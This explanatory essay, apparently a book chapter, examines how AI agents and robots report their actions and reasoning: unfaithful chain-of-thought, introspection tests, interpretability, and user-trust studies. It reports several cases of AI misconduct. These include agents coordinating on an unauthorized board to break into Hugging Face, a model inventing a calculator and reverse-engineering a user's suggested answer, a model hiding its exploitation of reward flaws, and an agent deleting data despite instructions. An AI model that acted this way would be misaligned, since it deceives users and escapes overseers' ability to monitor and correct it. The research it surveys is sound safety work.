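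Zhao's experiment suggests a better way to report what an agent does. Events in the task, such as a completed grasp, triggered Pepper's announcements, so the robot didn't have to describe how its errand had gone. An agent's summary usually comes from the same model that did the work. Whether that model can explain why it acted is a separate problem, but the user doesn't have to rely on it to learn what the agent did. The software that carries out the agent's commands registers each one, including those that fail, and could show a short list of states that the model doesn't write: reading files, running tests, failed, trying again, waiting for approval.

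It makes sense for an agent to ask for approval before steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, but to repeat harmless searches without asking. Zhao's participants decided about perhaps one or two retries each, for a single bottle of water. An agent that asked before every retry could interrupt its user hundreds of times in an afternoon, and most people would soon click "yes" without reading. The request should also come from the software that would run the command, since Lemkin had given his instruction in words and the agent was still able to delete the data.

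### When the hidden party is another agent

Even a complete list of one agent's commands may leave out important actions if other agents are involved. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

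For anyone supervising agents, the number of agents involved is as important as the break-in. A person who opened the record of one agent out of 1,200 might have seen a few messages and taken them for an oddity. Investigators can see the scale of the contact only if they have the logs and compare the agents with each other. This is a different job from checking whether each agent has done its task.

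Contact between agents also makes it harder to tell what each one can do alone. If one agent finds a solution and posts it, the others can use it, and their results will look like independent successes. An evaluator who scored the agents separately would credit each with the group's work, much as NEO's owner may credit the software with folding done by a remote operator.

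## Why a machine's account of its own state and reasons may be wrong

A complete log can show that an AI agent deleted a file, but not why. With some machines, the reason is just as easy to record. Suppose an engineer gives a home robot three rules, in order of priority:

1. If the battery is below 20%, go to the charger.
2. Otherwise, if someone has called, go to them.
3. Otherwise, tidy the room.

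Only one rule applies at any moment, and the program stores that rule's number. A screen on the robot could use the number to show "Going to charger: battery at 18%", so an owner who had called the robot would know why it drove away. The screen would be wrong if the battery sensor were faulty, or if the engineer changed the rules but forgot to update the wording. Either error would be easy to find, because anyone who can read the program can compare it with the screen.

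A robot run by a neural network has no such rule to display. The network's internal state is a list of many thousands of numbers, such as 0.13, −2.41 and 0.07, which change with every word or camera image. Nobody labelled these numbers, and most don't stand for any one thing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single artificial neuron typically performs many different functions.

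### What a robot's speech display reveals

Pepper, the humanoid that announced progress in Zhao's fetching experiment, normally displays the words its speech recognition produced on a chest tablet when a person stops talking. In *Should robots display what they hear?*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) studied how visitors to a Paris science museum used this display. Their Pepper's replies came from a rule-based chatbot, which used only the displayed words from the visitor's last remark and ignored tone and gestures. A visitor who asked about dancing and saw "dentist" on the tablet would therefore know why the reply was about teeth.

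The transcript display drew people's eyes away from the robot. Rudaz and Licoppe analysed 44 visitors who wore eye-tracking glasses, half with the transcript and half with a blank tablet. They measured where each visitor looked in the three seconds after each of the visitor's first 20 remarks, a minute in all. Visitors with the transcript looked at that part of the tablet for 27 seconds on average and at the robot's head and body for 18. Those with a blank tablet looked at the same area for 6 seconds and at the robot for 38.

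The transcript also changed what people counted as a mistake. In two conversations that Rudaz and Licoppe examined closely, people accepted a robot's action, such as a handshake, until they read on the tablet that the robot had misheard them. They then treated the same action as a failure. This rarely comes up between people. Someone who mishears a greeting but returns it causes no trouble, because nobody can see what they heard.

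Rudaz and Licoppe warn designers against adding transcripts lightly. But two conversations are too few to show how often a transcript spoils an exchange, and the people who changed their minds had learned something true. It may not matter in a museum chat that the handshake was a coincidence, but an owner who plans to send the robot for medicine needs to know that it misheard.

The transcript on Pepper's tablet explains the robot's replies only because simple rules connect the words to the reply. If a language model wrote the replies, the tablet could show the same words just as accurately, but they wouldn't explain the reply, because it would depend on unlabelled numbers inside the network.

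### Three ways to get a reason from a network

Suppose a robot run by a neural network puts a glass in the bin, and its owner wants to know why.

An engineer can work out an explanation afterwards with a second program that covers one part of the camera image at a time and runs the network again. If its score for "bin" falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when the rim is covered, but only to 0.88 when the stem is, the rim probably mattered. A widely used method called LIME makes many such changes and fits a simple formula to the results.

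This kind of explanation can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. If the glass has a crack in the rim and another in the base, and either is enough to send it to the bin, covering just one leaves the score at 0.90, so the program would report that neither crack mattered. Covering both at once would reveal the error, but an image divided into 20 parts has more than a million combinations to try. A covered patch can also look like damage, so the cover itself can change the score.

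If the owner asks the robot about the broken glass, its language model will readily produce a reason, because its training text is full of people giving reasons. The answer will probably sound like what a person would say, whether or not the network followed similar reasoning.

A researcher could also search the network's activity for a pattern that seems to stand for "cracked", then suppress it to see whether the arm still moves towards the bin. This directly tests whether the pattern causes the movement, but the researcher can still draw the wrong conclusion by mislabelling the pattern or overlooking another that does the same job.

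### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's stated method with measurements of its internals. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The measurements showed two calculations running side by side. One made a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

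Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, while training gave it a way of doing sums that nobody had described.

A user could check the answer with the schoolbook method. But the model did not use that method, so it is little help in predicting the model's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. In a simplified version of the model's method, a rough estimate of 101 would lead to 105, an error that a user who believed the schoolbook account would have no reason to expect.

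The researchers also traced cases in which the model wrote out its working. To find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and the researchers' measurements were consistent with this. When it could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one.

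In a third case, the problem required multiplying that cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. The measurements showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written working consistently led to the new one. To the user, the working would have looked like an ordinary calculation that happened to confirm their answer.

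### How often reasoning text mentions a planted hint

Three sums are too few to show how common this is. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what caused the answer. To measure faithfulness on a large scale, researchers need a cause they already know. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues created one by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

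A made-up question shows how the test works:

1. The researcher asks which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Saturn. The model answers B, which is correct.
2. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint counts as having influenced it. If it gives any other answer, the researcher sets the case aside.
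4. Another AI model reads the chain of thought. If the text says that the professor is an expert and is probably right, it has acknowledged the hint. If it argues that small planets spin faster and leaves out the professor, it is unfaithful.

Chen and colleagues found, according to Young, that when a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The 12 models Young tested, some of them from early 2026, averaged 69.7% over 10,276 influenced answers. Their rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

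Most of the difference between the two studies probably comes from their methods, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies. Comparisons within his study are more reliable and suggest some progress. DeepSeek's newer model scored 15 points higher than R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than its older QwQ-32B. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

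The kind of hint also mattered. Young tried each one 5,976 times.

| What the hint said | Answers it influenced | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
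| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The lowest figure is probably too low. Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is then truthful. Young also tested moving the target answer to the top of the list without adding any text, and models switched to it 186 times. If about 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also unrelated to the hint, the models acknowledged the hint in 231 of the other 464 cases, or about 50%.

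It is also hard to judge whether a text has acknowledged a hint. Young's second scoring method, which began by searching for key phrases, gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while the AI judge gave 53.9%. Nearly all the texts mentioned the professor, but the AI judge classed only about half as relying on the professor's view. A person reading the same texts would also have to decide whether each one relied on that view or only mentioned it.

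Every hint in Young's table pointed to a wrong answer, and models may acknowledge correct hints less often. He cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

People who read only the final answer learn much less than those who read the chain of thought. In a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the chains of thought mentioned it and none of the final answers did. Young says the models suppress what they recognise. A simpler explanation is that he asked them to select one option, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, the user doesn't find out about the hint. Many companies also show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, which may omit details.

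A chain of thought can also mislead about when the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites researchers who measured models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. They found that some models had settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still deciding.

### When a robot writes out its plan

Some robots now produce a chain of thought too, writing a plan such as "pick up the cracked glass, then open the bin" before they move. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes how the results of a robot's actions can differ from its plan. An owner who is watching can notice this when, for example, the plan mentions the bin but the glass ends up in the cupboard. When the action matches the plan, it is much harder to notice that something else caused it.

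Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that it "remains poorly understood" whether the text these models produce reflects how the robot chooses its actions. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to score whether the text fits the camera image and whether each step in it follows from the one before. They then used the scores as a reward in training a robot model.

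In an artificial test of rare situations, the robot model trained this way was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading alternative. That is a good reason to train robots this way, but the critic only checks whether the text is accurate and coherent. It doesn't check whether the text caused the movement. The language model's account of adding 36 and 59 was also coherent, but it didn't describe how the model produced its answer.

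### What incomplete reasoning text is good for

Defenders of chain of thought reply that it can be useful without being complete, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose hints influence 30 answers out of 100, the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 70% of those cases, and it never mentions a hint that had no effect. Then the chain of thought acknowledges a hint for 21 answers. Hints influenced 9 of the other 79, so a reader who sees no mention of a hint can lower their estimate of the chance of influence from 30% to about 11%. Final answers acknowledge the hint in only 29% of the influenced cases, so a reader who sees only the final answer, with no mention of a hint, can lower the estimate only to about 23%.

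A stronger version of the reply applies to tasks that a model can't do without writing. A model can follow a hint just by copying a letter, which takes no working. But a plan to move money through several accounts and then alter the records has many steps, each depending on the one before. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each word, so on a long task it uses the text to store intermediate results, much as a person uses paper for long division. Anyone monitoring the text would have a good chance of seeing the plan.

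Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by inserting a mistake halfway through. If the answer changes, the model relied at least partly on the text; otherwise, it may not have used the text. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models, the results varied substantially from task to task. So the same model's reasoning may deserve much less confidence on some tasks than on others.

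OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in code, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the defenders' argument, but as models improve, they may need no written working for tasks that now take pages of it.

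Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, and the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. A written plan to do harm in a chain of thought is strong evidence and worth acting on, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that the model has no such plan, especially if the task was easy for it.

### Whether a model can detect a change in its own activations

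A planted hint is part of the question. Anthropic has also tested whether a model can report something that researchers insert directly into its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes these experiments, which date from 2025:

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and records its activations.
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for other words. The remainder, *v*, is a list of numbers that roughly represents dust.
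3. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that someone may inject a "thought" into the model's network, and asks whether it detects one.
4. As the model responds, the researcher adds *v* to its activations *h* at one layer of the network, so that they become *h* + *αv*. The number *α* sets the strength.

To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and name the right concept in a coherent answer. It also had to report the injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have guessed the injection from its own output.

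When concepts were injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. When no concept was injected, Anthropic's released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Injecting concepts did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain its successes.

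The model failed more often than it succeeded. With "ocean" injected, it once denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. The explanation in step 3 also helped a lot. Without it, when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. An ordinary user's question would be more like this one.

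*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. The table gives each model's rate at its best layer, leaving out incoherent answers.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

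When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then make up an answer. Even the detection is uncertain, because at one setting an injection led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. But Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is genuine.

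In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that detecting changed activations in Lindsey's test amounts to introspection. In that test, "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the results can't show which one a model detects. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations directly. Four open-weight models frequently reported these as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The researchers note that a simple rule could report tampering whenever activations grew too large, without representing the model's own state. Such a rule might still be useful, but a user couldn't tell from it whether the problem was in the prompt or in the model.

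Other work suggests that models detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that signs of detection appear in a network's middle layers and fade before the output. It cites an experiment in which removing a model's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training can also help. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model that, after extra training, detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where in the text the model says it occurred.

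These results make it plausible that developers could train models to report some internal states accurately, but they don't show that current models do so unprompted. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) injected a state representing pain into models. The state changed their behaviour, and researchers could detect it in the activations at the point where the answer forms. Yet when asked, the models did not report it more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. They could learn to name the state without error, so they were capable of reporting it.

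A user who asks an assistant whether anything is influencing its answer should therefore give little weight to a "no".

### What interpretability can tell a user

Interpretability doesn't depend on the model's own account. For the addition study, Lindsey and colleagues built a "replacement model", a copy of Claude in which 30 million features replace many of the original neurons. A feature often represents something a person can name, such as Texas or "ends in 5". The researchers traced which features led to an answer, then tested the result on the original model. When Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it wrote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, it wrote "Sacramento". This is much better evidence of a cause than the model's own explanation, because changing the supposed cause changed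 the answer.

The method also revealed a goal that a model had learned not to disclose. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and had penalised it for mentioning them. One feature linked to those flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only 1 of 100 cases when the same short texts appeared outside a conversation. One way the model exploited the flaws was to add an unrequested verse to a poem. When the researchers suppressed the related features, the chance of this fell from about 48% to 12%. However, they already knew what to look for, unlike someone auditing an unfamiliar model.

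The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only a small part of what the model did. It also doesn't explain how a model selects which earlier words to draw on. The researchers could show that Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer to the cosine problem, but not why it used that answer.

Tracing a model's computation was also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours for every 50 words, a 5,000-word chain of thought would take 300 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. Researchers may be faster now, especially with help from AI, but nobody can yet offer tracing as a routine check on each answer.

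The researcher also needs access to the model's internals, which the user of a chat app doesn't have. A developer can run these tests before release and publish the results, but the user then has to take the company's word for them, as Romo owners did with DJI's server logs.

Users can repeat the hint experiment themselves. Someone who wrote "I'm sure my landlord is in the wrong" before asking about a lease can open a new chat, with saved memory turned off, and ask the question without that sentence. If, over several tries of each version, the assistant sides with the tenant only when the sentence is there, the opinion probably influenced the answer, even if the reasoning never mentioned it.

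## What experiments show about disclosure and trust

A tenant who discovers that an assistant's opinion of her lease depends on how she words the question understands the assistant better than before. She may or may not trust it less afterwards, consult it less often or make a better decision about the lease. Experiments on disclosure measure four different outcomes, which people often merge under the word "trust":

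- Understanding is how accurately someone can describe what a machine does and why.
- Stated trust is how much they report trusting it, usually in a questionnaire.
- Reliance is how often they follow its advice or leave a task to it.
- Decision quality is how often the final decision is right.

People's stated trust in an AI, their willingness to follow its advice and their use of its explanations do not necessarily change together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who said they trusted an AI more were also more likely to follow its advice. But stated trust was only weakly related to how often people used the AI's explanations in their decisions (*r* = 0.26), accounting for about 7% of the differences between people in that use.

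### More reliance without better judgement

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its user accepts 70% of its answers. The developer then adds an explanation to every answer, and the user now accepts 85% of them, whether they are right or wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 56 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
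| Wrong answers rejected | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 80% | 80% |

Reliance rose by 15 percentage points, but users became no better at spotting errors, so the answers they accepted were as likely to be wrong as before.

Decisions can still improve. If every case is a choice between yes and no, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so the user's correct decisions rise from 62 (56 right answers accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected) to 71 (68 accepted and 3 rejected). The gain comes entirely from deferring more often to an AI that is usually right, and accepting every answer would have produced 80 correct decisions. An explanation that only persuades therefore helps only if the AI is usually right. With an AI that is right in only 40 of 100 cases, the same explanations would reduce correct decisions from 46 to 43.

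### A live view of a robot's decisions

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) provides some of the clearest evidence on how well people understand what a robot is doing. The study used a small tracked robot that roamed a pen searching for people and flashed its lights when its sensors indicated one. Its program ranked six goals by priority, including sleeping to save the battery, avoiding obstacles and detecting humans. A live diagram showed these goals and highlighted whichever was active.

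In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, 23 of them with the display beside it. In a second experiment, at a science centre in Bristol, 55 adult visitors watched the robot itself for at least three minutes, 27 of them with the display switched on. Everyone then described what the robot was doing and why. A researcher scored the descriptions from 0 to 6 without knowing which group each person was in.

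| | Video, no display | Video, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the description (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Thought the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display improved accuracy by more than 1.5 points in both experiments, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. People were poor judges of whether they understood the robot. Two-thirds of those who saw the plain video said they knew what the robot was trying to do, but the group as a whole scored less than a third of the available points. Several people noticed a bucket in the pen and decided that the robot meant to throw something into it.

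There is reason for some caution about the size of the gain, because people asked to describe the robot's task could read "Detect Human" off the display. In the science-centre experiment, the researchers also switched the display on and off for periods of the day, so a visitor's group depended on when they came. Neither experiment tested whether people who understood the robot better made better decisions about it.

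In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its decisions aloud and found an improvement comparable to that from a display. But across all the experiments in Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds* (2018), average accuracy never exceeded 59%. On video, the talking robot also made people much more confident that they understood it, and Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones.

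Wortham argued in The Conversation that if robots were transparent enough, people would always know what the robots were doing and would not need to trust them. That might be true of someone who watches a simple robot continuously, but an owner at the office isn't watching, and even the people in front of the display missed about 40% of what there was to understand.

### Telling people and asking them

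Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, studied stated trust. They showed 200 people four two-minute videos of a coach, a client and an animated robot with access to the client's activity tracker. In each video the robot first talked to the client alone and then joined a session with the coach. The videos differed in three ways:

- With low transparency, the robot told the client only what types of data it had collected. With high transparency, it also told the client what it had inferred, for example that a calendar entry for "date night" might mean intimate activity.
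- With user control, the robot asked the client's permission before sharing anything with the coach.
- A proactive robot volunteered information during the session, while the other kind waited for the coach to ask.

Participants rated their trust in the robot and how appropriately it had handled privacy, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Transparency | User control | Proactive | Trust | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
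| Low | No | Yes | 3.96 | 2.77 |
| High | No | No | 4.10 | 2.94 |
| Low | Yes | No | 4.46 | 4.17 |
| High | Yes | Yes | 4.81 | 4.75 |

Participants rated the videos with user control an average of 0.6 points higher for trust and 1.6 points higher for privacy. They ranked the robot's request for permission as the biggest influence on their ratings. They apparently cared that the robot asked, even though the client in those videos approved everything and the robot was free to share all of it with the coach.

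It is tempting to conclude that transparency works best in combination with control. High transparency came with 0.35 points more trust when the client had control and only 0.14 points more when the client did not. But three features with two settings each make eight possible videos, and Nilgar and colleagues used four. The robot was proactive in exactly the two videos where transparency and control were both present or both absent, so two explanations fit the trust ratings perfectly:

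1. Proactivity has no effect, and transparency adds 0.14 points without control and 0.35 with it.
2. Transparency always adds 0.245 points and proactivity always adds 0.105. With control, the two add up to 0.35. Without control, the transparent robot is the one that isn't proactive, which leaves 0.14.

No analysis of these four averages can separate the explanations without the missing videos. The apparent effect of control could in principle also be a joint effect of transparency and proactivity, but that joint effect would have to be large, and the participants' own rankings suggest that control was responsible.

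Trust can also rise without becoming better informed. Raters trusted the robot more when the client gave permission without hearing what it had inferred (4.46) than when she heard everything but had no say (4.10). In the first case, her permission meant little because she didn't know that "activity data" included a guess about her sex life.

### Showing what a robot sees and hears

*What did you hear and what did you see?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people talked to a real robot, a small humanoid called NAO. The final sample was 92 people, mostly of student age, who asked it questions chosen from a list. Sometimes NAO failed to respond. The experimenter then showed one group the robot's camera view and explained that it had not captured their faces. A second group saw the speech recognition system's confidence level for their words, a third saw both, and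 a fourth saw neither and tried again.

People who saw the camera view had fewer privacy concerns than those who did not (2.62 against 3.22 on a seven-point scale) and accepted the robot more readily (5.40 against 5.02). Their trust was about the same (5.58 against 5.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Showing speech confidence had no overall effect on privacy concerns, acceptance or trust, but it reduced privacy concerns among people who did not see the camera view and increased them among people who did.

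Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefits of transparency outweighed the discomfort of seeing one's own face on a robot's screen. But the display also showed people how to move so that the robot would answer, and they may have liked it for that reason. The finding that concern returned when people saw both systems is tentative, because each of the four groups had only about 23 people and the effect barely reached statistical significance.

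The robot's cameras and microphones worked the same way for everyone, so the privacy risk was the same in all four groups and only the level of concern changed. The experiment can't show which level of concern was right. The camera view showed people what the robot could see but not where the images went. Several participants said they weren't worried because they had revealed only their face and voice. One noticed that the camera might also pick up details in the background.

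### Following a robot against one's own memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, asked what people would do when a robot contradicts them. In their video, a healthcare robot tells its user at 4 p.m. that it is time for their medication, but the user remembers it being due at 5 p.m. The low-transparency robot only repeats the information, while the high-transparency one explains in detail and shows its records. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. They asked 176 viewers to put themselves in the user's place and decide what they would do.

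Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) followed the robot. Neither transparency nor sociability had a statistically significant effect on this choice or on stated trust. Transparency did change what people thought had gone wrong:

| Most likely reason for the discrepancy | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 50% | 22% |
| The robot malfunctioned or had wrong information | 20% | 19% |
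| Someone else changed the robot's settings | 5% | 35% |

People's decisions varied with these beliefs. Among those who blamed the user, 87% followed the robot, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who suspected someone had changed its settings. As these differences would suggest, fewer people followed the high-transparency robot (52 of 83) than the other robot (61 of 83). The gap is about 11 percentage points with a margin of error of about 14, so the study was too small to establish whether transparency reduces reliance.

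Wang and colleagues interpret the 68% as overtrust. That is hard to justify for the whole group, because the video did not reveal which time was right, and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. The better evidence is that 40% of those who suspected the robot was faulty or that someone had altered it (28 people) still took the medication at the time it suggested. Like the people in the experiment Pagliarani and colleagues cite, who obeyed a visibly faulty home robot while rating it untrustworthy, they had a warning and did not act on it. It would be easier to call the 28 people's choice a mistake if they had been deciding for themselves, with real pills and the option of calling a pharmacist.

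### What explanations add to decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Participants | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
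| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The average person with an AI and its explanations did better than about 70% of people working unaided (*g* = 0.52), but better than only about 54% of people who saw just the AI's answers (*g* = 0.09), where 50% would mean no difference. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the answers. Explanations that show which features mattered, give similar examples or describe what would have changed the answer did not differ significantly in their effect.

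Haag's analysis covers the accuracy of decisions but not reliance, so it can't show whether the small gain came from catching more errors or from deferring more often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured the two separately. They had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI that drew on photographs and technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate but didn't help them catch more of the AI's mistakes. People followed the AI more often whether its advice was right or wrong. The worked example above shows the same pattern, in which accepting more advice raises the score without improving judgement.

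Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. They followed the AI more when the two conclusions agreed, but their decisions did not change when the conclusions conflicted, although a conflict seems more useful to know about. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement did not make it more likely to be right. Participants could not have known this, and their mistake was reasonable because outside the experiment two sources that agree usually are more likely to be right. Still, it shows how readily people treat extra detail as confirmation.

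Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by copying it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found, in an exploratory analysis, that explanations increased reliance mostly when the AI was wrong. That is worse than the worked example, where reliance increased evenly whether the AI was right or wrong.

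### When an explanation is cheap to check

Explanations are most useful when they make an answer easier to verify. Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that her landlord can't keep the deposit and refers her to clause 14 of the lease, which she can read in a minute. If the assistant instead says it has weighed all the relevant provisions, she has nothing to check and can judge the answer only by its tone. The reference to clause 14 helps her even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, because she can check the answer against the lease itself.

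According to *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), users weigh the effort of checking against the benefit and accept advice uncritically when checking takes too much effort. An explanation can affect both the effort and the perceived benefit. For example, suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and an error takes an hour to fix. Accepting an answer unchecked then wastes an average of 12 minutes, so a reliable check is worthwhile if it takes less than that. A precise reference might shorten the check from 30 minutes to 1. But if a fluent explanation makes the user think the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, she will expect to lose only 3 minutes by not checking, and will skip a five-minute check that would have been worthwhile.

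*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model made participants more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't evaluate its content.

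In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions trusted the AI less, while those who used its explanations trusted it more. Checking the evidence may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked it because they already distrusted the AI. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

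*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that suggests which settings to try next when each trial takes a lot of time or money. The explanations improved people's performance, understanding and trust without extra mental effort, and the researchers found no sign of overreliance. The format made no difference. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that explanations help when they show where the model's reasoning differs from the user's own. For example, a car buyer who has seen rust in the photographs and reads that the AI based its price on mileage has a specific reason to doubt that price.

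### Notices that nobody reads

Accurate information has no effect on people who don't notice it. Whenever Wortham's robot went to sleep, the live display highlighted "Sleep". Only one of the 23 people who saw the video with the display mentioned sleep when asked why the robot kept stopping. This was partly because of how the question was worded, since the robot also stopped briefly to look around. In a later experiment, Wortham gave the robot a bee-like cover. People looked at the bee and paid less attention to the display, so it improved their understanding less.

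The right amount of detail also depends on the reader. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people with a lot of AI experience preferred explanations with numbers and equations, while those with little experience found them overwhelming and preferred pictures.

In a home, the main problem is likely to be repetition. Suppose a robot sends its owner 40 notices a day, each notice takes three seconds to read, and only one a month matters. To find it, the owner would have to spend an hour a month reading 1,200 notices, and almost anyone would give up. If the software sent only the 20 most unusual notices each month, the owner could read them all in a minute, but the important one might not be among them. Somebody has to decide what counts as unusual, and a manufacturer may not want to include a notice that an employee viewed the owner's kitchen.

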